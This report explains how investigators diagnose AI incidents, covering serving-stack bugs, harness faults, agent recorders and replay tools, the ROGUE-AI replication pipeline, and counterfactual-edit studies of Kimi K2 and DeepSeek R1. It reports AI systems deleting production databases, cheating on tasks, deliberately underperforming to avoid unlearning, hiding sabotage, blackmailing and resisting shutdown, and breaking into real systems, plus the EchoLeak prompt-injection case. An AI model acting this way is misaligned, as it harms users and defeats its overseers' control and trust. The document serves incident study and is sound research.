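An earlier workaround had hidden the bug. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its TPU servers occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature 0, and it added the workaround. Engineers later traced the dropped tokens to a mismatch in numeric precision. The model computed its probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler could convert some operations to 32 bits, which the chip's vector processor handles natively. Two operations could then rank different tokens as the most probable.

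Suppose, for example, that one operation computes the highest token probability as 0.5012 in 32 bits, while another rounds it to 0.5 in the 16-bit format. If the software keeps only tokens with a probability of at least 0.5012, it discards the most likely token.

On 26 August, Anthropic deployed new sampling code that fixed the precision mismatch, and removed the workaround because the cause seemed to be gone. The workaround had also been hiding the bug in approximate top-k, so removing it exposed users to that bug. The post doesn't describe a typical symptom. When the sampler loses the best token, it has to choose a worse one, so an answer could go wrong at any point without looking corrupted.

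The bug was hard to reproduce because it appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. It also depended on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Engineers isolated the faulty operation in a short piece of code and sent it to the XLA:TPU team. The same code returned the right result on a CPU, so a replay on a CPU would not have reproduced the bug.

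Anthropic acted on different levels of evidence for different models. It confirmed the bug on Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change on 4 September. For Opus 3, it reversed the change on 12 September after noticing that users' complaints matched the bug. Its engineers could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 after a long investigation, but reversed the change there too as a precaution. Anthropic's post does not include the share of requests affected for any of these models.

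### What a normal answer on a clean stack proves

An investigator who replayed a logged prompt from one of these incidents on a correctly working stack would have expected a normal answer. That result would be consistent with a fault in the original servers, but also with an unlucky sample from a healthy model, an incomplete transcript, or the wrong checkpoint. More replays help only up to a point, because a service with millions of users regularly produces events too rare to appear in a few hundred continuations.

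Suppose a teacher-forced pass on the working stack gives the recorded Thai token a probability of one in a hundred million. A correct sampler with a top-p of 0.99 would have excluded that token before drawing. If the transcript, checkpoint and sampling settings are genuine, then the original stack either miscomputed the probabilities or misapplied the cut-off.

A missing top token is harder to detect. If the top token has a probability of 90%, a correct sampler still picks another token 10% of the time, so the investigator would have to show that this happened more often than expected across a long transcript. Detection is easier at temperature 0, where any recorded token that wasn't clearly the most probable is suspect.

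For the routing bug, if she has both server configurations, she could run the pass on each and see which gives the recorded tokens the higher probability. Even small differences per token add up over a long answer. If the long-context configuration makes each token 2% more probable on average (using the geometric mean), it makes a 1,000-token answer about 400 million times more probable. She would also have to check that ordinary rounding differences don't produce a similar gap.

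To blame a particular component, she has to bring the fault back. She rebuilds the stack that served the request, confirms that the bad answers return, and then replaces one component at a time until they stop. She can do this only if the operator logged the stack's version, its numeric precision and the route the request took. Without those details, a replay that fails to match tells her only that something was different. The log would need at least the following for each request:

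| What to log | What it would have shown in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Server pool and its configured context length | That a short request had gone to a long-context server |
| Type of chip and identity of the server | That the character corruption and the top-k bug occurred on TPUs |
| Version of the software and configuration | Whether the request came before or after a faulty deployment |
| Compiler version, compiler flags and the precision of each sampling operation | That two operations could disagree about the top token |
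| Sampling algorithm, including whether top-k was exact or approximate | That the server could drop the top token |
| Batch size at each step | Whether the conditions for the top-k bug were present |

Published dates are a poor substitute for a version number on each request. The post gives 25 August in one place and 26 August in another for the deployment that exposed the top-k bug. Anthropic's status-page incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the problem as lasting from 26 August to 5 September, which is a day later than the post's repair date for Haiku 3.5. An investigator couldn't tell from these dates which software had handled a request made on a day when they conflict.

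The investigator would also need the old software. Anthropic responded to the bug by switching to exact top-k and running more operations in 32-bit precision, which made serving slightly less efficient. The company warns that this can slightly change which tokens fall inside the top-p cut-off. A replay on the repaired servers would therefore use a different sampler from the one running during the incident.

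### Finding the faults without reading the conversations

Anthropic's engineers had less access to the evidence than the investigator in these examples. The company's privacy and security controls limit how and when engineers can see users' conversations with Claude, particularly those that users haven't submitted as feedback. Anthropic acknowledges that these controls protected users but kept engineers from examining the interactions they needed to identify or reproduce the bugs.

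Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers well from a single mistake, so a wrong token mid-answer may not change the score. Engineers knew that complaints were increasing but had no clear way to connect them to recent changes. When complaints surged on 29 August, nobody immediately linked them to that day's load-balancing change.

Most of the serving details in the table contain none of the user's words, so an operator could attach them to every complaint and count complaints by server pool or software version without anyone opening a conversation. This would probably have exposed the routing bug, since complaints would have clustered on the long-context servers. Engineers would still have depended on users submitting their conversations to get prompts to replay.

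After the incident, Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and said it would run quality checks continuously on its production systems. A check that runs only on a test server can't detect a routing error in production. The company also promised better tools for debugging conversations that users submit, and asked users to keep reporting problems through the `/bug` command in Claude Code or the thumbs-down button in its apps.

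### When the harness changed the input

In spring 2026, users again complained that Claude had got worse, mainly in Claude Code. Fortune (2026) reported cancelled subscriptions and quoted a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD who called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, traces the complaints to three changes to the product around the model. The API and the servers that ran the model were working normally.

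In one of the changes, Anthropic deliberately lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium on 4 March, because long periods of thinking could make the program appear frozen. Users found it less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April. Claude Code sends the effort level to the API as a parameter, so an investigator needs that level as well as the sampling settings to replay an interaction.

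Another change, on 16 April, added a line to the system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100 words. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the length limit on 20 April. Removing lines one at a time was a counterfactual edit applied to a whole test suite instead of a single transcript.

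The remaining fault was a bug in how Claude Code managed its context. From 26 March, the program was supposed to clear the model's older reasoning once when a user resumed a session after more than an hour, to make resuming cheaper. Instead, it cleared the reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the latest block. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, the agent also lost its reasoning from the current turn. As it worked, it had less and less record of why it had chosen its earlier steps, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and make odd tool choices.

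Anthropic's staff had trouble reproducing this bug too. It affected only sessions that had been idle, an unrelated experiment on internal servers interfered, and a separate change to how the program displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April. More of its staff now have to use the public build of Claude Code.

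A replay would have given different results in this case than in 2025. The servers were healthy, so feeding the model the exact tokens it had received would have tended to reproduce the forgetful behaviour, even on a clean stack. If the replay had used a full conversation log, which included the reasoning missing from the model's original input, the agent would have looked normal.

A difference between the full log and what the harness sent to the model could change the verdict on an incident. Suppose the agent that deleted the customer's database had written, twenty minutes earlier, that the database was live and should be left alone. In the full log, the deletion looks like misalignment, since the agent apparently had that information when it acted. If the harness had cleared that reasoning before the agent issued the command, the model may no longer have had information that the database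 was live, and a mistake becomes the more likely explanation. The investigator can tell the two cases apart only if the operator logged the request that the harness sent.

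## Recording and re-running agents: NovaFabric and ROGUE-AI

A log of the user's prompt and the agent's answer is not enough to rerun a session, because most of the agent's later inputs come from outside the conversation. These include tool results, files, web pages, the current time and sometimes a summary that the harness has put in place of earlier text. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) mentions a user who told an email assistant running on the agent software OpenClaw to suggest deletions but not make them. The assistant lost that instruction when it compacted its context, and it deleted more than 200 emails. A log of only the prompt and the outcome would not show that the instruction had been lost, so the assistant would appear to have disobeyed it.

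### What a recorder saves

An agent recorder saves what passes between an agent's program and the model, tools and services it uses. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes one that records model calls, tool calls and routing decisions, the points where a rerun could turn out differently. For each, it saves the input, output, model version and sampling settings. It also numbers repeated calls to tell them apart. Recording took a median of 23 microseconds per call, which is negligible next to the roughly three seconds a small model on a laptop took to answer.

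In a full replay, the agent's program runs again and receives the recorded output at each of these points, without contacting the real model or tools. If an investigator replayed the session in which the agent deleted the customer's database, the program would issue the delete command again and get the original confirmation, but no real database would change. This protection covers only the calls that the developer marked for recording. Any other call runs live, which is dangerous if it can delete something.

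A full replay in this sense tests the software around the model. It doesn't run the model, so it can't show whether the model would make the same choice again. Chawla and Koul also offer cut-point replay, which runs chosen steps live with new code and takes the rest from the record. In one of their six test incidents, a trading tool sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000, when the request was to sell about $1,000 worth. Chawla and Koul fed the recorded order to a new version of the tool with a cap on trade size, and it blocked the sale. A full replay would have returned the recorded sale whatever the new code did.

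They then made 192 small changes to the repaired tools. Cut-point replay caught every change that let the recorded unsafe action through, and full replay caught none. But the test incidents had only three steps each and used a fixed script in place of the model.

### When the agent makes a new call

To find out how often the agent would delete the database, the investigator has to let the model generate new continuations. Suppose the original agent listed the databases and immediately deleted one, but in a new continuation it first checks when that database was last used. The log has no response to that query because the original agent never made it. Counterfactual edits run into this problem even more often, since they may change what the agent does next.

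She could stop each continuation at the first call without a recorded result. Everything the model has read up to that point is genuine, but the stopped runs are not a random sample, because the cautious runs are the ones that make unrecorded calls. If 40 of 100 continuations delete the database at once and 60 are stopped when they ask a new question first, the true deletion rate could be anywhere from 40% to 100%. Discarding the 60 would make it look like 100%.

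If she has a snapshot of the files and database from before the deletion, she can restore it in a sandbox and let the agent continue there. New commands then return real results. Wang and colleagues test destructive actions in a real shell because an imitation would hide how commands such as `rm` and `git` interpret file paths. But the snapshot has to come from the right moment, and it doesn't include outside services. A payment provider or a website will have changed since the incident, and she can't safely repeat a payment.

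For such services, *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests having a language model simulate the tool results. A simulator can answer any call, but it may invent the detail that decides the outcome. For example, the agent may stop if the simulator reports that someone used the database five minutes ago, but go ahead if it reports no activity for a year. The investigator can check the simulator only on calls whose real results are in the log.

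According to the same post, a close copy of the environment is particularly important for counterfactual edits. Running the edited and unedited transcripts in the same copy helps because the copy's errors are then present in both runs. The investigator can trust the difference between the two deletion rates more than either rate alone, unless the edit leads the agent to a part of the environment that was copied inaccurately.

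### NovaFabric's replay modes

*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes the October 2026 release of an open-source agent recorder of the same name. The recorder saves each run as a folder of files with the model calls, tool calls and software environment. It intercepts calls as they leave the program, so it records what the program sent even if the agent framework reports something else. A record like this would have shown that reasoning was missing in the Claude Code bug.

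The recorder also removes credentials that match known patterns, though its scanner can miss passwords and personal data. Because of these removals, a teacher-forced pass on the saved text may feed the model different tokens from the original ones. If the recorder fails, the agent keeps running and the record has a gap, which NovaFabric notes in a separate file.

The release has five replay modes:

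| Mode | What it does | Guarantee or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic | Displays the record | Runs nothing and works on every recording |
| Semantic | Scores recorded responses by text similarity | Runs nothing and compares wording, not meaning |
| Exact | Checks for a fixed software environment and a seed on every call | Runs nothing and only reports whether the run qualifies |
| Mocked | Reruns the agent's program with recorded model and tool results | Stops at any divergence by default |
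| Intervention | Reruns the program with a substituted model response | Experimental; a substituted tool result changes only the output record |

NovaFabric does not claim to replay hosted models exactly, because providers change weights and routing without notice, so sending the same prompt a month later is a new experiment. A September paper on an earlier release, also titled *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), describes an exact mode that did rerun the model if the operator still had the same weights, software and data. It guaranteed identical output only if the original run had been deterministic. In the October version, the exact mode is only an eligibility check, and no mode resamples a model from a chosen point. An investigator could use NovaFabric's recordings to do that, but would need the checkpoint and other software.

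Mocked replay avoids the branching problem by stopping if the program makes a model call with no recorded response, makes a tool call that matches nothing in the record, or leaves a recorded response unused. The operator can instead allow unmatched tool calls to run live, with separate permissions for reading, writing, effects on outside systems and calls of unknown type. NovaFabric reports network connections during a replay but doesn't block them, so a sandbox is still necessary.

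The September paper tested mocked replay on ten scenarios in which agents decided whether to release software. None of the replays contacted a live model, but only two of the ten finished, because NovaFabric could not yet supply recorded tool results. The October release supplies recorded results for tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to tools, and for some other tools. Seyedkazemi Ardebili has not repeated the evaluation with these changes.

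In the same tests, the recorder logged every expected model call and MCP tool call, but on average it covered only 65% of the types of evidence each scenario should have produced. NovaFabric digitally signs its records, which reveals later changes by outsiders. The signatures don't prove that a record was accurate to begin with, because anyone with the signing key can sign a false one.

### ROGUE-AI: rebuilding incidents from public reports

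Outside researchers usually have no recording at all. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as still nascent, and most public accounts of agent failures come from news stories and company posts. Wang and colleagues built ROGUE-AI, published in November 2026, to test the causes that such accounts name. It's a pipeline of AI agents from several vendors:

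1. Search agents collect reports, and a verifier compares each one with the most detailed source it can find, such as a company's own postmortem. Of 253 incidents, it corrected 76 records and found that sources contradicted two. One of these was a story about an AI agent that had supposedly deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show. The broadcaster's investigation blamed human error.
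2. An analyst agent turns the report into a causal claim with five parts: the task, the environment, the hazard in it, the agent's action and the resulting harm.
3. A builder agent creates an offline environment with the hazard and a matched control without it. Where the report leaves out a detail, the builder uses a neutral default.
4. A model from another vendor reviews the result, and scripts check that a reckless agent can cause the harm in the incident version but not in the control.
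5. The models under test run in both versions. Ordinary code then inspects the files, databases and sent messages to decide whether harm occurred, because agents often misreport what they did.

The quantity of interest is the hazard's effect on the probability of harm:

τ = Pr(harm | hazard present) − Pr(harm | hazard removed)

In July 2025, for example, Replit's coding agent deleted the production database of SaaStr, a customer, during a freeze on code changes. According to the report, the cause was that the agent's development work and the live site shared a database. In the rebuilt version, a user asks the agent to fix a search function, and the project's tests recreate a table in the shared database. An agent that runs the tests to check its fix therefore wipes 1,206 production records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database. Current models wiped the records in about half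 of the incident sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions.

Wang and colleagues built 108 replications of 96 incidents, at $3.28 each, and ran five current models three times in each version. Depending on the model, 18 to 33% of incident sessions ended in the reported harm, compared with at most 1% of control sessions.

ROGUE-AI's headline replication rate is 89%, but a replication counts as successful if just one session causes harm. The five current models met that standard in 57 of the 108 replications, or 53%, and the difference from the control was statistically significant in 32. Another 39 succeeded later, 23 with older or weaker models and 16 after changes to the rebuilt environment, such as giving the agent more turns. The 89% shows that most of the reported mistakes are possible for some model, but it is weak evidence of how often a current agent would make them.

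### Harm without an attacker

Of the 199 incidents that qualified for replication, 72 had caused harm in real use, and 62 of those involved no attacker. Only two involved prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads. More often, the agent acted on the wrong target, such as a live database, or took a high-impact step that someone would have had to confirm in a human process. By contrast, 88 of 89 demonstrations by researchers involved an attacker.

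The figure of 62 comes from the incident reports, not the replications. Language models labelled each incident, and a second labelling agreed with the first in 66 of the 72 cases on whether there was an attacker. Wang and colleagues excluded incidents in which the agent's owner was malicious, which raises the share without an attacker, and the catalogue contains only public incidents. Still, the result gives investigators reason not to assume that a harmful command came from a planted instruction.

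Wang and colleagues also looked for causes within individual sessions. They cut 208 harmful sessions at the first harmful step and had the same model choose that step five more times, both with the context unchanged and with one edit at a time. They counted an edit as a cause if it at least halved the harm and a neutral note of the same length did not. At least one edit met this test in 118 of the 208 sessions.

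In 63 sessions, removing the task's request for the harmful step, or the pressure to take it, was enough to prevent it. In 53, a warning in either the first or the last tool result was enough, which suggests that the agent had not recognised the hazard. In 42 others, the model usually repeated the step even with a warning immediately before it. A simple lack of information explains these cases less well, though the model may not have taken the warning into account.

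### What public reports leave out

A reconstruction can show that a hazard is enough to produce the reported harm in some agent, but not that it caused the original incident, because reports seldom include the model version, the system prompt, the harness, the earlier conversation or the tool result just before the harmful action. Different builders fill these gaps differently. When a second AI system rebuilt 11 incidents from the same records, the overall harm rates were similar, but for only 6 of the 11 did both versions give the same result on whether the incident recurred.

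A failed reconstruction doesn't refute the incident report. Twelve of ROGUE-AI's replications never reproduced the reported incident. For seven of them, the reports described the destructive command but little of the session that led to it.

Ezell and colleagues set out what investigators would need instead. They look for causes in the system's design, in the context of the task, and in the agent's own errors of observation, understanding, decision or execution. Besides the prompts, settings and tool states described earlier, they ask for:

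- Logs from every component, including filters and any second model that checks the agent's output.
- A change log for each version, covering training data and methods as well as the harness.
- Each tool's version, documentation and error messages, and any instructions the agent received for using it.
- How the agent gained access to the tool, including whose credentials it used, and what the tool knew about the user.

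Only the user can provide some of this information, such as the permissions they granted or the software on their computer. Ezell and colleagues propose putting redacted logs in the incident report and keeping the complete logs for investigators who request them.

Ezell and colleagues illustrate the problem with EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot disclosed by researchers in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. The public advisories described the attack but not how the model had processed the email, so Ezell and colleagues could not tell whether the model had mistaken the instructions for a user's request or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. EchoLeak was also one of ROGUE-AI's 12 failed replications. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the models Wang and colleagues tried, called the planted requests an attack and refused.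 Without Microsoft's logs, nobody can tell whether the original model was less cautious or the rebuilt email was less convincing.

### Correct answers that the log does not support

Even with a complete log, an investigator, or an AI system that reads it for her, can reach unsupported findings by guessing to fill a gap. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (October 2026), Yun, Kim and colleagues tested this on 64 actions by agents in a simulated bank. In one case, the agent read a bill, sent money to the account number in it, and cited its source as "in-3". The log showed that the number appeared in the bill, but a reader also needed the table that links each identifier to a record to establish that "in-3" meant the bill.

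Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6-luna, read the logs with and without this table. Without it, Sonnet found every earlier record that contained the value in question. In 28 cases, however, identifying the cited record required the table, so the right answer without it was that the evidence was insufficient. Sonnet still named a source in 26 of these cases, and 22 of those answers matched the full record, so a test that scored only correct answers would have given it credit for 22 guesses.

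With the table, the evidence justified 49 of Sonnet's 64 answers, up from 26, and 49 of GPT-5.6-luna's, up from 38. The number of Sonnet's answers that agreed with the full record rose only from 46 to 49, because many of its guesses without the table had been right. Each model still made 15 errors with the table. A simple program that matched text and looked up identifiers made none, and correctly declined to answer when the table was missing.

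Yun and colleagues recommend that operators preserve the original request, the tool calls and results in order, the agent's own account, and the table of identifiers. Agreement between two AI readers is a poor substitute for the table, because in 11 cases both models gave the same correct but unsupported answer. Even with the table, a citation shows only which source the agent named. An investigator would have to change the bill and run the agent again to find out whether the bill influenced the transfer.

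## Testing why a model acted: case studies on Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1

An investigator who can rerun a model can test an explanation of its behaviour by checking whether the explanation's predictions hold. *Model Incrimination* (also published as *Model Forensics*) and its companion post, *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, do this for models that cheated, deceived or deliberately underperformed. Much of the work concerns two Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek R1. Anyone can download their weights, so outsiders can keep both models and repeat the experiments indefinitely. Researchers with the weights can also prefill a model's reasoning or measure the probability of a phrase it never wrote, which many closed services don't allow. The same group's earlier post, *Why did my model do that?*, uses these techniques but doesn't examine activations.

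### A commit blocked by old errors

In the main Kimi case, a user asks the model to improve type checking in a software library. The model has to install a hook that runs a type checker before every commit (a saved set of changes), add a small marker file, and commit that file. But the library already contains many type errors, so the new hook blocks the commit. Kimi can either fix all the errors first or violate the prompt by using a workaround to commit without fixing them. It used a workaround in 13% of runs.

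In its chain of thought, Kimi often wrote remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work", and sometimes argued that its own approach was more proper than the user's. The researchers hypothesized that Kimi was lazy, meaning that it tended to do whatever took less effort. If so, the workaround rate should fall smoothly as they removed type errors from the library, and it did.

Kimi might instead have mistakenly thought it should leave the errors alone. The first result fits this explanation too, because a careful programmer might fix three old errors without comment but consider three hundred to be outside the scope of the job. If Kimi thought this, it should sometimes recommend leaving the errors when asked about the same situation in the third person, as if someone else were doing the task, but it never did.

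### Asking the model about its own cheating

The third-person check shows that Kimi can recognise the right course of action, but not that it did so while working. Another case in *Why did my model do that?* shows how much the two can differ. Kimi K2 Thinking had 15 guesses to find a secret number between 1 and 1,024, using a program whose "higher" or "lower" hints were wrong 30% of the time. The program's source code revealed which file held the number, and Kimi cheated by reading that file in 76.8% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards whether this had been a legitimate solution, it answered yes about 80% of the time, but it never did so when they asked in the third person. A commenter on *Why did my model do that?* suggested trying intermediate framings, such as asking about "a different instance of the same model".

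A model's answers about hypothetical cases can also fail to predict what it does. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes tests on a later model, Kimi K3, which never chose a shortcut in 200 written dilemmas. But it cheated in 83 of 120 runs on programming tasks where a test contradicted the correct solution.

The researchers also looked for the point at which cheating became likely in the secret number task. Kimi typically first mentioned cheating late in a very long chain of thought, at a median of 88% of the way through. After each paragraph, the researchers measured the probability that the next one would begin with "But maybe we can cheat", a phrase Kimi often used. The probability of those exact words rose early in one group of runs and often stayed above about 1 in 22,000, while in the other group it fell below 1 in 480 million. About 80% of the first group ended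 in cheating, compared with few of the second.

The difference seemed to come from the opening paragraphs. The model was more likely to cheat when it began by discussing the rules, the grading and what it was expected to do than when it went straight to the search problem. Kimi K2.5, a more capable model, cheated in only 6 of 99 runs. But when the researchers resampled one of those six from the end of its first paragraph, the model cheated in 25 of 29 continuations, although that paragraph did not mention cheating. An investigator who resampled only from the model's first mention of cheating would have missed the earlier point at which cheating became likely.

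### Looking for a cover-up

The researchers concluded that Kimi's workarounds in the type-checking task were intentional, then tested whether it knew the developer would disapprove. They let Kimi choose the scope of a review of its work, knowing that only a broad review would reveal a workaround. If Kimi was hiding something, it should have chosen the narrow review more often after using a workaround than after fixing all the errors. The researchers never observed this. They concluded that the laziness was real but that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment, and added that they "could easily be wrong".

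The result could have other explanations. Kimi may have recognised the test and behaved accordingly, or it may not have understood what each review would reveal. It may also have known that it was breaking the rules but been unwilling to hide it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* advises investigators to give little weight to a failed prediction unless they have good reason to think the test would have worked, such as a positive control. Here, the researchers could instruct a copy of Kimi to conceal its workaround. If that copy also asked for the broad review, the test could not detect concealment. A large sample would also require many sessions, about 770 to collect 100 workarounds at a rate of 13%.

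Even a perfect test for concealment would leave part of the question open, since a model can knowingly break a rule and say so. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Kimi K3 clearly explained the conflict between the task and the faulty test in 70 of its 83 cheating runs, and asked the team to correct the test. Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in all 120 runs and never explained the conflict. Misalignment doesn't require secrecy under the definition by Shah and colleagues, so Kimi K3's openness would not rule it out. The review test is better suited to finding a model that would resist oversight, which is the more dangerous case.

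### DeepSeek R1 and the arithmetic test

DeepSeek R1 deliberately gave wrong answers in a test adapted from earlier research on scheming. The model had to answer ten easy arithmetic questions, and found a document stating that it would be "unlearned" instead of deployed if it scored above 50%. R1 underperformed in 60.5% of runs, which looks like self-preservation. It was able to answer the questions, since it scored below 50% in only 5 of 432 runs when the researchers reversed the rule so that a low score had the bad consequences.

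The chain of thought suggested a different explanation, that R1 had read a description of consequences as an instruction. In one run, R1 worked out all ten answers, then wavered over what the user wanted: "We are to be deployed? Or we are to avoid unlearning?" It concluded that it was supposed to get at least five wrong. The researchers suggest that training may encourage this kind of misreading, because a surprising document in a training task is usually there for a reason.

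They tested the explanation with two sets of edits that kept the consequences but made it clearer that the user was not asking for a low score. One removed a sentence about wanting to see whether the model could be deployed, marked the passage on consequences as a comment for developers, and made the document longer. The other moved the passage to a changelog, indicating that the rule still applied but the user had not meant the model to see it. With the edits combined, R1's rate fell to 4.2%. The rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 31.6% to zero.

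A model that wanted to be deployed would still have had a reason to fail, so the result is good evidence for confusion. It isn't conclusive, because the edits also made the consequences less prominent, and a model may take a threat less seriously when the threat appears in a changelog. The researchers are less confident about o3 because they could not read its full chain of thought, which they rely on for ideas about what to test. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that even with a monitor that could correctly answer any yes-or-no question about a model, investigators would still have to work out which questions to ask.

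R1 was also more likely to hide sabotage by a "previous instance" of itself than by a developer, a reason for deception that a person might not think of. In this test, R1 found a note from the previous instance, which had made an evaluation too easy so that nobody could accurately assess models for use in autonomous weapons. When asked whether it had noticed anything suspicious, R1 answered no in 46.9% of runs. The rate fell to 7.4% when the note came from a whistleblowing developer with the same motive, while for other models the same change at most halved the rate. An ethical objection to weapons therefore doesn't fully explain R1's deception.

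R1 often wrote in its reasoning that it was the same model that had written the note and should therefore act consistently with it. The researchers checked whether R1 found its own notes more believable, but it expressed doubt about the note at similar rates in both versions. They then resampled any sentence about the previous instance as R1 wrote its reasoning, repeating this until none remained. Deception fell to 33.0%. That drop was only about a third as large as the one from changing the note's author, so those sentences probably explain only part of the effect.

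### Earlier diagnoses that changed

Counterfactual edits have also changed how researchers interpret some well-known results. In Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, which tested 16 models from several developers, some models blackmailed a person to prevent their own shutdown. Two findings cast doubt on the obvious explanation that they were trying to survive. In the experiment by Hopman and colleagues described earlier, removing one line of the prompt cut Claude Opus 4.1's rate from 86% to 18%. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, Macar and colleagues found that sentences about self-preservation in the model's reasoning had a negligible effect on the blackmail rate.

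Both findings are evidence against a strong drive to survive, though neither explains the remaining 18%. The second finding is also limited because, as the secret-number case shows, a sentence can have little effect because earlier text has already made the outcome likely.

The drop itself can mean different things. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, argue that a blackmail rate measures how often a model causes harm but doesn't explain why. They consider cases where a model must either do something harmful or give up a goal, and split the rate into two factors:

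P(harm) = P(model does either) × P(harm, if it does either)

The other runs end without a resolution, for example because the model escalates the matter or never finds the relevant emails. A blackmail rate of 18% could mean that the model makes the choice in 90% of runs and blackmails in 20% of those, or that it makes the choice in 20% of runs and blackmails in 90% of those. An edit that produced the second pattern would have made the model less likely to make the choice but left its preference for blackmail largely intact. When Jaipersaud and Creager tested Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model, in simulated agent tasks, low rates of harm came mostly from runs without a resolution, and less from refusals. An investigator should therefore count unresolved runs separately before and after an edit.

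Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing misaligned behaviour in its original blackmail tests, so a newer Claude model cannot replace Opus 4.1 in a repeat of Hopman's experiment. Outsiders can use Opus 4.1 only as long as Anthropic offers it.

Shutdown resistance is a similar case. In one experiment, models solving maths problems disabled the mechanism that would have shut them down, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that the models were unsure whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. The resistance disappeared once the prompt stated that the shutdown instruction came first, so a clear instruction is enough to prevent the behaviour, at least in this setting. The result is weaker evidence about the motive, because a model with a mild preference for staying on might also obey a sufficiently explicit instruction.

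*If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten such reinterpretations. In one, Kimi K2 Thinking was asked to write a prompt to improve an older model's maths, and it often copied the validation answers into the prompt. It stopped when the harness made it write down after every turn whether it was at risk of doing this. The researchers attribute the behaviour to poor judgement, although the added question may also have made Kimi expect closer scrutiny. The post compiles the ten cases to show that alarming behaviour often has a benign cause, so an investigator can't use them to estimate how likely a benign cause is in a new incident.

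### Many motives for one behaviour

Many motives can produce the same action, and an investigator can test only those she has thought of. When Claude Opus 4.5 invented web search results after finding defamatory material about Anthropic, this looked like deception to protect the company. Anthropic's explanation was that the model had taken the material for a prompt injection and had learned in training to ignore such attacks.

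Several motives can also operate at once and mask each other. In the fundraising-email case, Kimi K2.5 warned investors about a client's surveillance of an ethnic minority. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden reduced the rate of warnings only from 65% to 59%. After the researchers had removed several other reasons for concern, the same change reduced the rate from 19% to 3%.

Kimi's stated reasons didn't settle why it edited the email. When it had to justify its edits, it cited protecting investors in every run with a warning, legal compliance in 97% and ethics in 84%, yet removing the ethical content changed its behaviour most. Ethics was not the whole explanation, though, because Kimi's behaviour also varied with the recipient. It raised the alarm in 88% of emails to the company's board, 29% of those to a reporter and 11% of those to landlords. A purely ethical objection should have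 depended less on the recipient's financial stake.

It is also hard to establish what a model understood when it acted. *AM-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for misaligned agents, grades whether a model's written reasoning shows that it understood the situation and the consequences, and whether it justified its action. For five models, including GPT-5.5, misaligned actions came with partial reasoning more often than with full reasoning. These cases fall between misalignment and mistake, although a model may also consider things it doesn't write down. Anthropic faced this problem in a real incident when Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet.

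### Whether a model has motives at all

A more basic objection, which *If we had a misalignment warning shot* credits mostly to Jack Lindsey, is that a model may have no coherent motive to find. Different parts of a network may conflict, and the underlying language model may also influence a response in ways that aren't part of the assistant character it plays. Blackmail in one test would then be weak evidence that the character is generally unethical.

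The post's reply relies on its broad definition of a motive as any simple factor that helps to explain behaviour across situations. This definition makes the claim testable. R1's consistency with its previous instance meets the definition reasonably well, since the pattern also appeared when the reason for tampering was surveillance or the model's own retirement. But the pattern depended on the wording, and it weakened considerably when the note ended by telling R1 to make its own decision. DeepSeek V3.2's deception depended on particular combinations of who had tampered and why. The researchers had little confidence that they could predict its behaviour for a new combination, so by their own definition they had not found its motive.

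A commenter on *Why did my model do that?* argued that researchers should ask which pattern of reasoning a situation activates, and how easily a change disrupts it, rather than what the model wants. An investigator who took this advice would still do much the same practical work, editing the transcript and comparing rates, but the advice would change how far she generalised from the result.

Behaviour can be harmful even without a coherent motive behind it. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026, attributes much bad behaviour in current models to drives and heuristics, combined with motivated reasoning, rather than to coherent goals or intentional sabotage. It still calls this misalignment, and describes it as potentially catastrophic if developers don't solve it. On that view, Kimi's laziness counts as misalignment even if Kimi never tried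 to hide it.

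## Re-running the Claude Mythos 5 incident

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that several of its models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests. The models' reasoning had mostly described the targets as simulated or part of the exercise, and Anthropic largely accepted this at first. It then replayed the recorded sessions, much as other researchers had done with Kimi and R1 in staged environments. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) reports the results, which changed the company's diagnosis.

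### Four break-ins

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Anthropic uses such exercises to measure a model's hacking ability before release, and switches off its usual cyber safeguards for them. An outside company, Irregular, built the exercises in which the incidents happened. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. No prompt limited where a model could look for the flag. In each run, one model worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours.

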